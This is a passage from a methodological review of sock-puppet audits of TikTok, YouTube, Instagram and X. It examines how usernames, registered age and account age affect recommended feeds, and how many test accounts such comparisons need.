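The people operating the accounts had to judge on the spot which videos to like, and the Center doesn't mention hiding the usernames from them. "Mental health" is a broad category that includes ordinary insecurities, so a researcher who knew that an account was supposed to be vulnerable might have been a little quicker to judge a sad video relevant. A few extra likes early on could have led TikTok to show more sad videos. There is no sign that this happened, but the design doesn't rule it out.

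The researchers also put each video only in the category that fitted it best. A video about starving oneself out of self-hatred might belong under body image, mental health or eating disorders, so some of the apparent shift from body image to mental health could come from how they sorted videos like this. Together, those two categories rose from 185 videos to 266, a much less striking change than in either one alone. But the choice of category can't explain the whole difference between the arms, because the total for all four categories rose from 220 to 375.

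The Center included educational and recovery videos in its count, reasoning that researchers often can't tell what a video's maker intended and that well-meant videos can still cause distress. One of its examples of self-harm content shows a user trying to stop. Including them is a defensible way to measure how often a subject comes up, but it makes "harmful" a loose description of the 109 videos, an unknown number of which were about recovery.

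### The Center's case and TikTok's reply

The Center writes in its introduction that "TikTok identifies the user's vulnerability and capitalizes on it." Later, when calling for more transparency, it claims only that recommendations appear to vary with factors such as the username. The more cautious claim is fair, because two groups of accounts had the same registered age, countries and script, and one received far more videos about self-harm. That difference is a good reason to ask TikTok for an explanation and to run a larger experiment.

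The report's findings about the ordinary accounts don't depend on the names. TikTok showed one ordinary account a video discussing suicide after 2 minutes and 38 seconds, and showed one a video about eating disorders within 8 minutes. Researchers have since found related material in test accounts without relying on usernames. Amnesty International's *TikTok still steering vulnerable children and young people*, for example, reports that a test account's feed in 2025 included two videos of a trend that had come to encourage self-harm.

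TikTok disputed the study. It told ABC News that the sample was small and that the accounts didn't behave like real users (Yu, 2022, *TikTok pushes harmful content to teens every 39 seconds, new report claims*). According to Fox Business' *TikTok algorithm boosts posts about eating disorders, self-harm to teens, researchers say*, the company objected that the researchers skipped everything off the topic, liked only what was on it, and failed to separate harmful videos from helpful ones. It added that an account's name should not affect what the user sees.

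The complaint about unrealistic behaviour is reasonable when applied to the overall amounts, because few teenagers like every video about mental health and immediately skip all others. But the researchers used the same script on both sets of accounts, so the script alone can't explain why the sets differed. It could only have magnified a difference that came from something else, such as the name or chance.

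TikTok's statement about names is harder to assess. It fits the company's published lists of recommendation signals, which don't include the username, but those lists aren't necessarily complete, and TikTok offered no data. Fox 29's *TikTok boosts posts about eating disorders, suicide, report says* (2022) also reports that TikTok said the name "shouldn't" affect recommendations. Both outlets paraphrase this part of the reply, so it isn't clear whether TikTok had checked or was only describing how its system is meant to work.

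*CCDH pressured TikTok into action* (Center for Countering Digital Hate, 2024) credits the study with several changes to TikTok in 2023, including a 60-minute daily screen-time setting for teenagers and a button that resets the For You feed. None of the changes listed concerns usernames. There appears to be no published replication of the username comparison, and no independent reanalysis of the recordings.

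### How other auditors deal with names

The experiment most similar to the "loseweight" one took place on Instagram a year earlier. For the Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design*, researchers opened one account for a 29-year-old and another for a 14-year-old, and wrote phrases such as "My thinspo" (short for "thinspiration") in the biographies rather than the usernames. Instagram soon recommended accounts that promoted anorexia. But the researchers had also posted pictures of thin bodies and followed accounts devoted to them, so the biographies, the posts or the follows could explain the recommendations. They also had no neutral account for comparison.

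That experiment does show how strongly other people can react to a profile. A self-described anorexia "coach" contacted the first account after four days. Fairplay reports that one of the test accounts from this research gained 88 followers in five days of activity and another 686 during five weeks of inactivity. Fairplay attributes the later growth entirely to Instagram's recommendations, although people could also have found the account through its existing followers. On TikTok, the half-hour sessions probably left too little time for other people's reactions to matter.

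Most auditors choose names meant to have no effect. For their study of Instagram comments, Nutakki and colleagues gave all four accounts gibberish usernames, empty biographies and the same birth date. In *Echo Chambers in the Age of Algorithms*, Duskin, Schafer and colleagues (2024) tested how Twitter suggests accounts to follow. They gave 20 accounts nondescript names, left the photos and descriptions blank and chose no interests at sign-up, to avoid accidentally influencing Twitter's algorithms or how other users saw the accounts.

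Other audits vary different traits. *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (Saffari and Pierri, 2026) used 36 accounts that differed in registered age and country, with three accounts for each combination. Unlike the Center's audit, it therefore had some protection against a single odd feed skewing the results.

Neutral names keep the username from becoming a confound, but an audit that uses only neutral names can't test whether usernames have any effect. The names may not be fully neutral, either. A platform might treat a string of random letters as a sign of a bot and show every account in the audit a slightly unusual feed. Comparisons between the accounts would still be fair, since all of them would be affected in the same way, but the feeds might not represent what someone with an ordinary name would see.

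## Do accounts registered as 13-year-olds see different content?

Registered age appears to change advertising on TikTok. In one audit, two of three teenage accounts received almost no formal advertisements, while the matching adult accounts received hundreds. The evidence on ordinary recommended videos is weaker and mixed. One study found more harmful videos in the feeds of 13-year-olds than of 18-year-olds, but others found little difference between minors and adults. Most of these comparisons used only one or two accounts of each age, so chance could have hidden a modest effect or produced a false one.

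### Why a test of teenagers needs adults

All eight accounts in the "loseweight" experiment were registered as 13-year-olds, and Amnesty International's TikTok tests also used accounts posing as 13-year-olds. A study that uses only such accounts can show that TikTok will recommend a video about suicide to a 13-year-old, which may be all that a parent or a regulator needs to know. It can't show whether the registered age made the video more or less likely to appear. To find that out, researchers also need adult accounts that follow the same script at the same time. If the adult accounts were shown ten such videos and the teenage accounts five, TikTok's protections might have halved the teenage accounts' exposure, but a study of the teenage accounts alone would report only the five videos.

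To test whether registered age changes what a platform shows, a study needs adult accounts that do the same things as its teen accounts. The Cybersafety Research Center, a joint project of New York University and Northeastern University, tested 86 child-safety features on Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. The tests ran from December 2025 to June 2026 with support from the nonprofit Heat Initiative, according to i24NEWS's *Can you actually keep your kids safe online?* But the testers mostly used the adult accounts to pose as strangers trying to contact children.

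A safety feature passed if it worked as advertised and a child could realistically come across it. Northeastern University's *Most social media child safety features fail the test, Northeastern research finds* reports that 35 passed and 51 failed. Of the failures, 34 were broken, 8 worked but were hard to find in settings, and 9 never appeared even when the researchers tried to trigger them. Duffy's *More than half of social media child safety features aren't working* gives failure rates of 73% for Snapchat, 66% for Instagram, 55% for YouTube and 50% for TikTok. Fairplay's *Instagram teen accounts fail to protect children* (2025) summarises an earlier test of Instagram's Teen Accounts, which rated 64% of the safety tools ineffective and 17% fully functional.

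These audits test whether companies keep their promises, and they provide little evidence about how feeds differ by age. For example, when the testers used a minor's TikTok account to look up self-harm and disordered eating, TikTok suggested "how to pretend to eat your food" as a further search. That is a serious failure, but an adult account might have received the same suggestion or a worse one.

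An adult arm would also help to settle one of the companies' objections. The researchers never saw Instagram's "sensitive content" warning screens, and Meta replied that their feeds may not have contained anything sensitive. If adult accounts with the same script saw plenty of sensitive posts, Instagram was probably filtering them out for teenagers. If the adults saw none either, the test couldn't tell whether the warnings worked. (Snapchat made a different objection, that many of the findings came from deliberate attempts to get around its protections.)

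### More harmful videos at 13 than at 18

*Protecting Young Users on Social Media* (Eltaher, Miralles-Pechuán and colleagues, 2025) compared new accounts registered as 13-year-olds and 18-year-olds on YouTube, TikTok and Instagram. On all three platforms, some accounts only scrolled, watching 300 short videos for about 20 seconds each. On YouTube and TikTok, other accounts scrolled through 100 videos, searched for everyday terms such as "football", scrolled through another 100, searched for riskier terms such as "fasting", and scrolled through a final 100. None of the accounts liked, followed or commented on anything, and all of them skipped videos that weren't in English.

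The table shows the share of videos that the researchers classed as harmful.

| Platform and behaviour | Registered as 13 | Registered as 18 |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube, scrolling only | 15% | 8.17% |
| YouTube, scrolling and searching | 8% | 8.33% |
| TikTok, scrolling only | 7.83% | 5.67% |
| TikTok, scrolling and searching | 7.83% | 4.67% |

The younger accounts also saw more harmful videos on Instagram, largely because mild hate speech made up 5% of their feeds, compared with 1.33% for the older ones. The younger accounts usually saw harmful videos sooner too, in under five minutes, compared with about nine for the older accounts.

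The number of accounts is uncertain. The study lists ten combinations of platform, age and behaviour, which at 300 videos each would give the 3,000 videos it reports. But the reported rate of 8.17% would mean 24.5 videos out of 300, which is not a whole number. All the rates in the table fit a total of 600, so each probably combines two accounts. Either way, every comparison between ages depends on very few accounts.

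On YouTube, 13-year-olds' accounts that only scrolled saw 15% harmful videos, while those that also searched saw 8%, although both groups began by scrolling through 100 videos without searching. This gap of 7 percentage points is as large as the gap between the 13- and 18-year-olds' accounts. Searching for football and make-up may have changed the recommendations that much, but accounts with the same registered age might also differ by 7 points through chance. In that case, the difference between ages 13 and 18 might be chance too. Twin controls would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

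The researchers rated each harmful video as low, medium or high in severity. The low group, which includes satire, parody podcasts and stand-up comedy about sensitive subjects, accounts for nearly all of the age gap. Averaged over the five pairs of conditions, videos of medium or high severity made up about 0.8% of what was shown to accounts registered as 13-year-olds and 0.7% for those registered as 18-year-olds.

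Judgments about mild cases also depend heavily on who makes them. Each of the four researchers managed separate accounts, and a second person checked only the videos marked as harmful. If a stricter researcher happened to have more of the younger accounts, or if knowing that an account belonged to a "child" made a joke seem worse, the younger feeds would look more harmful than the older ones. The second check would correct some of this over-labeling, but it would miss mild videos that a more lenient researcher had let pass.

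If the gap is real, a safety filter can't easily explain it, because a filter should show younger accounts fewer extreme videos. Eltaher and colleagues suggest that younger users may engage more with extreme videos, so platforms learn to recommend more of them to this age group. The test accounts gave every video about the same attention, so the recommender would have had to learn this pattern from real teenagers and apply it to new accounts with a similar birth date. YouTube's 2016 system used age in roughly this way.

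### Comparisons that found little difference

*Pulling Back the Curtain* (Gallagher, Cooper and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), compared a YouTube account registered as a 13-year-old's with one registered as a 30-year-old's. The researchers gave both accounts a male profile, a location in Illinois and an interest in "male lifestyle gurus". They spent five days building up this interest, averaging 19 minutes a day, then recorded each account's homepage every six hours for a month. Judging by the accounts' birth dates, the test took place between mid-2022 and mid-2023.

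YouTube recommended 523 distinct videos to the younger account and 535 to the older one. 55% of the younger account's videos and 57% of the older account's never appeared on the other's homepage. ISD found about the same proportion for two accounts registered as 14-year-old gamers that differed only in gender. In two further pairs, where the accounts watched slightly different channels, the proportion averaged 77%. A 17-year gap in registered age was therefore associated with no more difference between feeds than gender was, and with less than a small difference in viewing was. ISD concluded that there were few conclusive signs of an effect of age or gender.

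This doesn't show that registered age has no effect. The study had no twins, and a single pair can reveal only a very large effect. ISD also started recording after the accounts had built up a history, by which time any influence of the birth date on the first recommendations may have faded. But the birth date didn't keep some kinds of video away from the younger account. Both accounts received videos of the misogynistic influencer Andrew Tate, although YouTube had banned him and neither account had shown an interest in him. The younger account also received videos that sexualised women.

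On TikTok, *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok* (2025) found that youth and adult accounts saw videos with nearly identical distributions of views, likes and comments. The comments were also about equally toxic, with few toxic ones in either group. But popularity is a poor guide to a video's subject, so the two groups could still have seen videos about very different things. For example, a feed full of football and a feed full of dieting could have the same average number of likes.

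### Advertisements and ordinary videos

Advertising has to be compared separately because different rules apply to it. *The DSA's Blind Spot* distinguished formal advertisements, which advertisers pay TikTok to show, from other commercial videos, in which a creator or brand promotes something without paying TikTok. Most of these other videos had no label. TikTok's recommender selects them the same way it selects any other video.

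The audit ran in Germany in December 2025. Each pair matched an account for a 16- or 17-year-old with one for a 20- or 21-year-old of the same gender and with the same interest. After a day of building up the interest, both accounts were active on TikTok at the same time for an hour a day over ten days. They watched, liked and saved videos on their topic and skipped everything else. The researchers dropped a fourth pair, interested in politics, because its videos were too hard to label reliably. The other three pairs saw 7,095 videos.

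| Interest and registered age | Videos seen | Formal advertisements | Other commercial videos | Profiling effect for other commercial videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty, 16 | 651 | 21 (3.2%) | 148 (22.7%) | 86 points |
| Beauty, 21 | 1,088 | 6 (0.6%) | 240 (22.1%) | 60 points |
| Fitness, 17 | 876 | 0 | 45 (5.1%) | 84 points |
| Fitness, 20 | 2,341 | 301 (12.9%) | 233 (10.0%) | 67 points |
| Gaming, 16 | 868 | 7 (0.8%) | 44 (5.1%) | 93 points |
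| Gaming, 21 | 1,271 | 208 (16.4%) | 93 (7.3%) | 87 points |

For fitness and gaming, the difference in formal advertisements is probably too large to be due to chance. A gap of 301 to 0 looks like the result of a rule, or of advertisers choosing to reach only adults. In the beauty pair, however, the teenager's account received 21 formal advertisements and the adult's only 6. European law doesn't forbid this, since its ban covers only advertisements based on profiling. With one account in each cell, we can't tell whether beauty is a real exception or one of those accounts was unusual.

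The last column measures how closely commercial videos matched an account's interest. For the 16-year-old interested in beauty, 136 of the 148 commercial videos (91.9%) were about beauty, compared with 5 of 89 (5.6%) for the other two teenagers. The profiling effect is the difference, 86.3 percentage points. Formal advertisements shown to adults had profiling effects of 10 to 16 points. Those shown to teenagers had no consistent effect, but there were only 28 of them, too few to establish that TikTok doesn't profile minors for advertising.

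The audit's headline finding is that teenagers received commercial videos with profiling effects "5-8 times" stronger than those of adults' formal advertisements. This comparison is a reasonable criticism of the law, which permits the weaker profiling for adults but doesn't cover the stronger kind for minors. It doesn't isolate the effect of registered age, because the type of advertising also differs. When the type is the same, the effects are 84 to 93 points for teenagers and 60 to 87 for adults. The teenager has the higher figure in all three pairs, but if age made no difference, all three would still lean the same way a quarter of the time. The accounts' behaviour explains the overall pattern more easily, since all six liked and saved every video on their topic.

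### A birth date changes several things at once

When an auditor changes an account's registered birth date, the platform may change several other things. It may filter out mature videos, choose more protective default settings, apply different advertising rules and perhaps start the recommender with different assumptions about the user's interests. Comparing accounts registered as 13-year-olds with adult accounts measures the combined effect of all these changes and can't separate the effect of each one.

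The effects of a registered birth date can cancel each other out. Suppose 8 in every 100 videos on an adult's feed are harmful. For a new 13-year-old, the model predicts more interest in risky stunts and selects 12 harmful videos per 100, but a filter replaces a third of them with harmless ones, leaving 8. An audit comparing the rates of harmful videos would find no difference, even though the birth date changed both the model's initial predictions and the filtering.

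Default settings can affect a feed less directly. Instagram makes teenagers' accounts private when they sign up, one of the features that passed the Cybersafety Research Center's test. Strangers can't follow a private account without approval, so a teenage puppet may build up fewer connections than an adult one, and recommendations based on connections may then diverge. Formal advertisements also leave less room for other videos. In the fitness pair, they took up 12.9% of the adult's feed. Other commercial videos made up 10.0% of that feed, or 11.4% with the formal advertisements excluded. An auditor interested in recommended videos should therefore remove formal advertisements before calculating percentages.

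In the United States, TikTok diverts anyone who enters an age under 13 to a restricted version without search, comments or messages. In *When Kids Mode Isn't For Kids*, Figueira, Chamarthi and colleagues (2025) tested whether age makes any further difference within that version. They ran 18 accounts in groups of three, on three phones at the same time, and recorded about the first 50 videos shown to each account. In half of the groups, the accounts had the same type of username but registered ages of 3, 7 and 11. In the other half, the accounts had the same age but usernames containing a girl's name, a boy's name or the word "user".

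The researchers found no statistically significant differences in the kinds of video shown to accounts with different ages or names. On average, accounts within a group had between 49% and 81% of the videos in their feeds in common. This fits a rule that takes effect at 13 and treats everyone below that age alike. But the samples were small, the test covered only the period soon after each account was created, and the restricted version draws on a limited stock of videos that TikTok says it curates with an outside company. The result is therefore weak evidence about the effect of usernames or ages on ordinary TikTok, where the recommender has far more videos to choose from.

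The bundle's contents also vary by place and over time. ISD opened American YouTube accounts for 13- and 14-year-olds without a parent's approval. Eltaher and colleagues found that YouTube required parental supervision for users under 16, and they chose the least restrictive settings. They therefore compared a loosely supervised account with an unsupervised one on YouTube, and stricter settings might have reversed the result.

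LSE's *New report signals more work needed in child online safety* (2026) reports that Meta, Google, TikTok and Snapchat have moved away from protective defaults towards tools such as parental controls. Audits may therefore need to take parental controls into account more. A sock-puppet account has no linked parent account unless the researchers create one. If protections depend on a parent switching them on, researchers may learn little from an unsupervised 13-year-old's account about what supervised 13-year-olds see.

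Researchers can't assume that every part of the bundle works, either. *Protection of minors on social media platforms* (2026), a study by vzbv, the German federation of consumer organisations, concludes that Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube all violate the Digital Services Act's rules on protecting minors. If a comparison finds no effect of registered age, the platform may have no relevant protection, or one that doesn't work.

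### When the platform assigns a different age

A platform may treat an account as a different age from the one the researcher registered. YouTube's age-estimation model, for instance, can override an adult birth date. This matters most when accounts registered at different ages follow the same script to keep the comparison fair, because a model that estimates age from behaviour would then give them the same estimate.

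Suppose a platform's rules reduce mature videos from 12% of the feed for users it treats as adults to 2% for users it treats as minors. If the platform wrongly treats three of ten adult puppets as minors, the adult arm will average 0.7 × 12 + 0.3 × 2 = 9%, and the measured gap will be 7 percentage points instead of 10. That gap is still a fair estimate of the effect of entering a different birth date for accounts that behave this way, but it understates the difference between users the platform treats as adults and those it treats as minors. Researchers could check for misclassified accounts by trying to open an age-restricted video on each one at the end of the test.

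Recommendations can also become more childlike without the platform changing the age it assigns to a user. Hilbert, Cingel and colleagues (2025), in *#BigTech @Minors*, studied minors who give a false age when they sign up, and found that YouTube, Instagram and TikTok quickly adjusted their recommendations. *Catching Dark Signals in Algorithms* (2025), which analyses data from an experiment by Hilbert's team, describes 12 profiles: an 8-year-old, a 16-year-old and a 16-year-old with mental health problems, each in male and female, Black and White versions. Hilbert and colleagues argue that the platforms could have usable knowledge of which users are children. That may be so, but a recommender can show more cartoons to someone who watches cartoons without using their age.

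Age checks also limit which accounts researchers can open. *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (2026), a study of the Chinese video apps Douyin and Kwai, registered its accounts for 12- and 13-year-olds as 14-year-olds because younger users had to verify their identity. The Center for Countering Digital Hate ran two of its accounts for 13-year-olds in Australia in 2022, but platforms there must now take reasonable steps to keep children under 16 from having accounts, according to *Most social media child safety features fail* (2026). Repeating that part of the experiment would mean giving a false age or testing an account that the platform is supposed to remove.

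A failed sign-up can affect later accounts on the same phone. According to Duffy, once someone enters an age under 13 on TikTok, the app doesn't let them try again with an older birth date on that device. If researchers set up a child's account and then reuse the phone for an adult's, TikTok may still treat the second user as a child. Researchers can avoid this carry-over by using a separate phone for each account and assigning ages to the phones at random.

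## Does a new account see what a long-used one sees?

A new account and a long-used one usually get different recommendations, but most of the known difference comes from how the older account has been used. It is still unclear whether time since sign-up matters in its own right. No published audit of TikTok, YouTube, Instagram or X appears to isolate its effect.

### Four kinds of account

Because an account's history normally grows with its age, researchers need four groups of accounts to separate the two effects: new and empty, old and empty, new and trained, and old and trained. A trained account is one whose history was built up by a script. Researchers have to run the same script on both trained groups over the same days, because otherwise the old accounts would also have longer or less recent histories.

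Comparing old and new empty accounts isn't enough. X, for example, scores strangers' posts more generously for new users. If the training script follows some accounts and researchers measure what share of the feed comes from strangers, they might find something like this (the figures are invented).

| | Empty | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| New | 100% | 60% |
| Old | 100% | 50% |

A new, empty account and an old, trained one differ by 50 percentage points, 40 from training and 10 from tenure. But researchers who compared only the empty accounts would find no gap and might conclude that X ignores tenure. Statisticians call this an interaction, because the effect of one factor depends on the other.

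### How to get an old account

Researchers can train new accounts quickly. The bots in *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (2025) watched about 500 videos a day, and at that rate a week-old account would have watched about 3,500. *It is just a flu* (2020), an audit of YouTube, offers a way to decide how much training is enough. A new account watches more and more videos, and the researchers compare its recommendations with those from earlier rounds to find when YouTube starts to personalise them.

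A script may also train an account less than it appears to. For *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) requested TikTok's data on their test accounts. The watch histories were almost complete, but most accounts' likes and follows were missing. The same thing happened to ordinary accounts used only through TikTok's website, so a script that likes videos in a browser may add little to an account's history.

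*Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) trained 25 accounts on left- or right-leaning channels, then checked whether their feeds reflected that leaning. The software requested a list of ten recommended videos and ended the session before any played, to avoid adding to the accounts' histories. This technique would be just as useful for empty accounts, since scrolling would give them a history.

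The old, empty account is the hardest to get. Researchers can open accounts and wait, but the platform may ban some before they are old enough. TikTok banned five of Mosnar and colleagues' accounts towards the end of their audit and 15 more afterwards, possibly because of faulty proxy servers. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Pecher, Tuna and colleagues, 2026) reports no losses among 68 accounts in up to 16 days. If a platform gradually removes the accounts that look most like bots, the old group will contain only the more convincing ones, while the new group still contains both kinds.

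Waiting for accounts to age also confounds age with sign-up date. If researchers test accounts opened in January and July on the same day, the platform may have changed its sign-up questions or default settings between those months, which could also affect what the accounts are shown. Researchers would have to repeat the test with accounts opened in other months to see whether all six-month-old accounts are shown similar recommendations.

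A quicker method is to empty a used account. The software in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023) resets its accounts by logging in and clearing the watch history. But outsiders can't check whether YouTube also discards everything it inferred from that history, such as the user's estimated age, so an emptied account may differ from one that was always empty.

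Researchers could also buy an old account or borrow one from a friend, but they wouldn't know its full history. A seller may have opened the account in bulk with hundreds of others, used it for spam or followed thousands of strangers. Clearing the watch history doesn't remove followers, and the platform may still have a record of earlier devices, phone numbers and warnings. Even if a friend describes an account's past honestly, nobody could reproduce ten years of use in a matching control account. An old account also comes with a username that somebody else chose, which is a particular problem in a study of usernames.

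### YouTube with and without a watch history

In the best-known comparison of new and trained accounts, *Measuring Misinformation in Video Search Platforms*, Hussein, Juneja and Mitra (2020) tested whether a user's registered age, gender, location and watch history affected how much misinformation YouTube showed. They did not vary how long the accounts had existed. They chose five subjects that attract conspiracy theories: the 9/11 attacks, aircraft trails, the shape of the earth, the moon landings and vaccines.

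The first experiments used brand-new accounts and recorded only search results. Eight accounts covered every combination of two genders and four age groups (under 18, 18–34, 35–50 and over 50), and all ran the same 49 searches from the same place in California. Other accounts searched from states where a subject was especially popular or unpopular. The researchers labelled each video as promoting misinformation, debunking it or neither. None of the three traits had a significant effect, with p-values above 0.99 for age, 0.48 for gender and 0.49 for location.

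For the second set of experiments, the researchers made 150 more accounts, 30 for each subject. Each account watched 20 popular videos in full. Depending on the account, the videos all promoted the conspiracy theory, all debunked it or were all neutral. After every video, the researchers recorded the next video YouTube had lined up and the top five recommendations beside it. The accounts then ran the searches.

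*Towards Understanding and Defending Against Algorithmically Curated Misinformation* (Juneja, 2023) reports that the traits did make some difference. Gender had a significant effect in five combinations of subject, viewing history and part of the site. Age had a significant effect in two combinations and location in one. Accounts registered as male received more misinformation in all but one of the significant gender comparisons. For example, among accounts that had watched neutral videos about vaccines, the male accounts got more misinformation in their top five recommendations.

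The two sets of experiments partly measured different things, so we can't conclude from comparing them that age and gender begin to matter once an account has a history.

| | Search results | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| New accounts | No significant effect of age, gender or location | Not recorded |
| Accounts with a watch history | No significant effect of age, gender or location | Significant effects in eight combinations |

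The traits made no significant difference to search results, either before or after the accounts had a history. They sometimes made a difference to recommendations for accounts with a history, but nobody knows whether they would also have done so for new accounts. *Investigating the impact of personalization on misinformation present in algorithmically curated content* (Juneja and Mitra, 2020) extends the finding of little effect to new accounts' recommendations, although the audit didn't record any recommendations for new accounts. The researchers could partly answer this question from their own data by comparing the recommendations that followed each account's first video with those that followed its twentieth.

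The eight effects are also less certain than their p-values suggest. Five subjects, three kinds of history and three parts of the site give 45 combinations for each trait, so chance alone would produce about two p-values below 0.05 per trait. That could explain the one effect of location. The two effects of age have p-values too small for that explanation (0.0004 and 0.00002), but those tests treated about 800 recommendations as independent when they came from only eight accounts, two in each age group. The age effects also don't form a pattern, since the over-50s received the least misinformation after watching neutral flat-earth videos and the 18–34s received the least after neutral vaccine videos. Some of the gender results compare a single male account with a single female one. In one such case, the p-value is below 0.000001, which is good evidence that the two feeds differed but not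 that gender was the reason.

Watch history had a more consistent effect, changing recommendations significantly for all five subjects. Accounts that watched 9/11 conspiracy videos were recommended more misinformation than those that watched neutral or debunking ones. For vaccines the effect ran the other way, and accounts that watched anti-vaccine videos got more debunking ones. But the researchers collected these recommendations beside the videos the accounts were watching, and YouTube presumably chooses them partly to suit the video on the page. Some of the apparent effect of history may therefore come from the current video. If every account had opened the same video at the end, the researchers could have told the two apart. (This problem doesn't affect the age and gender comparisons, because the accounts compared had watched the same videos.)

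Watch history had a statistically significant effect on search results only for vaccines, and barely (p = 0.04). *An Audit of Misinformation Filter Bubbles on YouTube* (2022), a later study designed for comparison with this one, found no such effect.

Juneja later found a similar divide between search and recommendations on real people's accounts. For nine days, a browser extension ran searches about the 2020 American election and followed chains of recommended videos for 99 volunteers, both in their own signed-in accounts and in a private window. The search results hardly differed, but the recommendations differed a lot. This shows how much personal data can affect recommendations, but it doesn't isolate the effect of account age. A private window also differs from a new account, since *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* found that YouTube's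 recommendations responded differently to viewing history in logged-out browsers than in logged-in accounts.

### What an audit of fresh accounts can miss

An audit that uses only fresh accounts will miss any effect that needs a history to appear. Suppose men and women who watch the same vaccine video tend to watch different things next, and YouTube's recommender uses that pattern. Gender would then affect recommendations only after an account had watched such a video. An audit that uses only trained accounts can miss early effects that fade as an account builds a history. The "loseweight" experiment used only new accounts, so even a clear result would have applied only to the first half hour of use.

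*It is just a flu* compared three accounts with different watch histories. It registered all three to 30-year-old women because Hussein and colleagues' audit suggested that age and gender matter once an account has a watch history. *The DSA's Blind Spot* recommends that future studies use longer-established accounts.

Auditors also have to choose which part of the platform to test. YouTube's search results seem to vary little from person to person, so finding that a username has no effect on them would not reveal much about whether it affects the homepage or the recommended videos.

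### Few follows and short sessions

Long-used accounts often follow more people than new ones, which can change a feed even if the platform ignores account age. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2024), in *Auditing the audits*, measured this on a simulated version of Twitter. They trained a model on volunteers' timelines to predict which tweets a user would like or retweet, then generated and compared two feeds for each of 6,363 real accounts over 15 simulated days. Both feeds used recent tweets from the people the account followed, one ranked by predicted engagement and the other with the newest first.

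They then varied how many people an account followed and how many tweets it read per session, two settings that auditors often choose arbitrarily. The table shows how old the typical tweet was in each feed.

| Simulated accounts | Newest first | Ranked by engagement | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following 10 to 100 people | 2.8 hours | 4.8 hours | 2.0 hours |
| Following a realistic number | 0.8 hours | 4.5 hours | 3.7 hours |
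| Reading 10 tweets per session | 0.4 hours | 4.5 hours | 4.1 hours |
| Reading 50 tweets per session | 1.1 hours | 4.5 hours | 3.4 hours |

Accounts that follow few people understate how much the ranking changes the feed. They have so few recent tweets to draw on that even the newest-first feed has to reach back several hours. Short sessions exaggerate the ranking's effect, since the first ten tweets in a newest-first feed are all very recent. A typical sock puppet that follows few people and reads little would be subject to both errors, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti write at one point that accounts with few follows may overestimate the difference, but their discussion and the figures above point the other way.)

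According to the study, three-quarters of Twitter users follow more than 150 accounts, but the puppets in a 2020 audit by Bartley and colleagues followed 55 to 59. If auditors compared a new account following 50 people with an old one following 500, they could easily mistake the effect of following more people for an effect of account age.

The simulation can't show whether the age of an account itself affects what it sees. It generates each feed independently, so the recommender never learns from what an account did the day before. The only account age the model uses as an input is that of the account that wrote the tweet.

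### Audits that follow accounts for weeks

Several audits have run the same accounts for days or months, but in each of them account age and viewing history increased together. In one of the largest, Pecher and colleagues gave 64 TikTok accounts an interest in a subject such as vaccination, climate change or American politics, spent a day building it up through searches, and then recorded the For You feed for 15 days. Four more accounts ran for nine days. The researchers used a language model to judge whether each video matched the account's interest, and the account watched, liked and bookmarked those that did. This design can show how a feed changes with use, but it can't separate the effect of account age from that of viewing history. By the last of the 15 days, an account was two weeks older and had also watched many more videos.

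Mosnar and colleagues ran new TikTok accounts for four sessions of 250 videos, about a day apart. Feeds moved towards less popular videos, even for control accounts that had shown no particular interest. The average play count of videos shown to these control accounts fell by 18% to 66% from the first 125 videos to the last 125. A brand-new account may therefore see more popular videos than one used for a few days.

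The researchers also report that when accounts liked videos on their chosen subjects, the share of such videos in the feed fell at first and rose sharply only after about 1,000 videos. If so, a short audit of a new account would end before the feed had adapted. The evidence is weak, though, because four sessions of 250 videos total only 1,000, so it is unclear how much of the later rise the researchers could have seen. TikTok also may not have registered the likes at all.

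The longest runs had the fewest accounts. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) used one TikTok account for about seven weeks and one Instagram account for almost four months, so neither could be compared with a newer account on the same platform. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti describe a Twitter audit in which Bandy and Diakopoulos collected tweets from eight accounts twice a day for 30 days in 2020. That audit compared ways of ordering the feed, not accounts of different ages.

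Some of these studies could have tested the effect of account age with a small addition. Pecher and colleagues, for example, could have opened a second set of accounts several months earlier, left them idle until the audit began, and then run the same script on both sets on the same days. Any consistent difference between the sets would have suggested an effect of account age or sign-up date.

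## How are feeds compared, and how many accounts does that take?

Even twin accounts can end up with quite different feeds, so a gap between two arms means little until researchers know how large a gap chance alone would produce. Finding that out takes many accounts. Detecting a moderate effect of a username or registered age takes about 63 accounts in each arm, and most of the comparisons described so far had four or fewer.

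### Four ways to measure a feed

The simplest measure is the share of the feed on a given subject. If 24 of the 200 videos shown to an account are about knitting, the share is 12%.

Reports for the public often give a rate instead, such as one harmful video every so many seconds. But a rate depends on how fast the script skips. Suppose one video in ten is relevant and the script watches each relevant video for 10 seconds. If it skips the other nine after 1 second each, the account gets a relevant video every 19 seconds. If it skips them after 15 seconds each, the account gets one every 145 seconds, although the mix of videos is the same. Kaplan and colleagues had their TikTok accounts skip after 0.2 to 2 seconds, while *Auditing TikTok's Recommender System with Sock Puppets* (Aarne, 2022) let accounts stay on uninteresting videos for up to 15 seconds. The "every 39 seconds" headline from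 the eight-account "loseweight" study also depended on how fast its script skipped.

A third measure is the time to the first relevant video. The script can't have influenced this time by engaging with earlier relevant videos, but it varies enormously by chance. If 1% of videos are harmful, the first harmful one will be the 100th video on average, but about one account in five will see one within the first 20. Auditors also tend to publicise the account that saw one soonest. With eight accounts, the earliest harmful video comes at about the 13th position on average, so an auditor can get a more alarming figure just by running more accounts.

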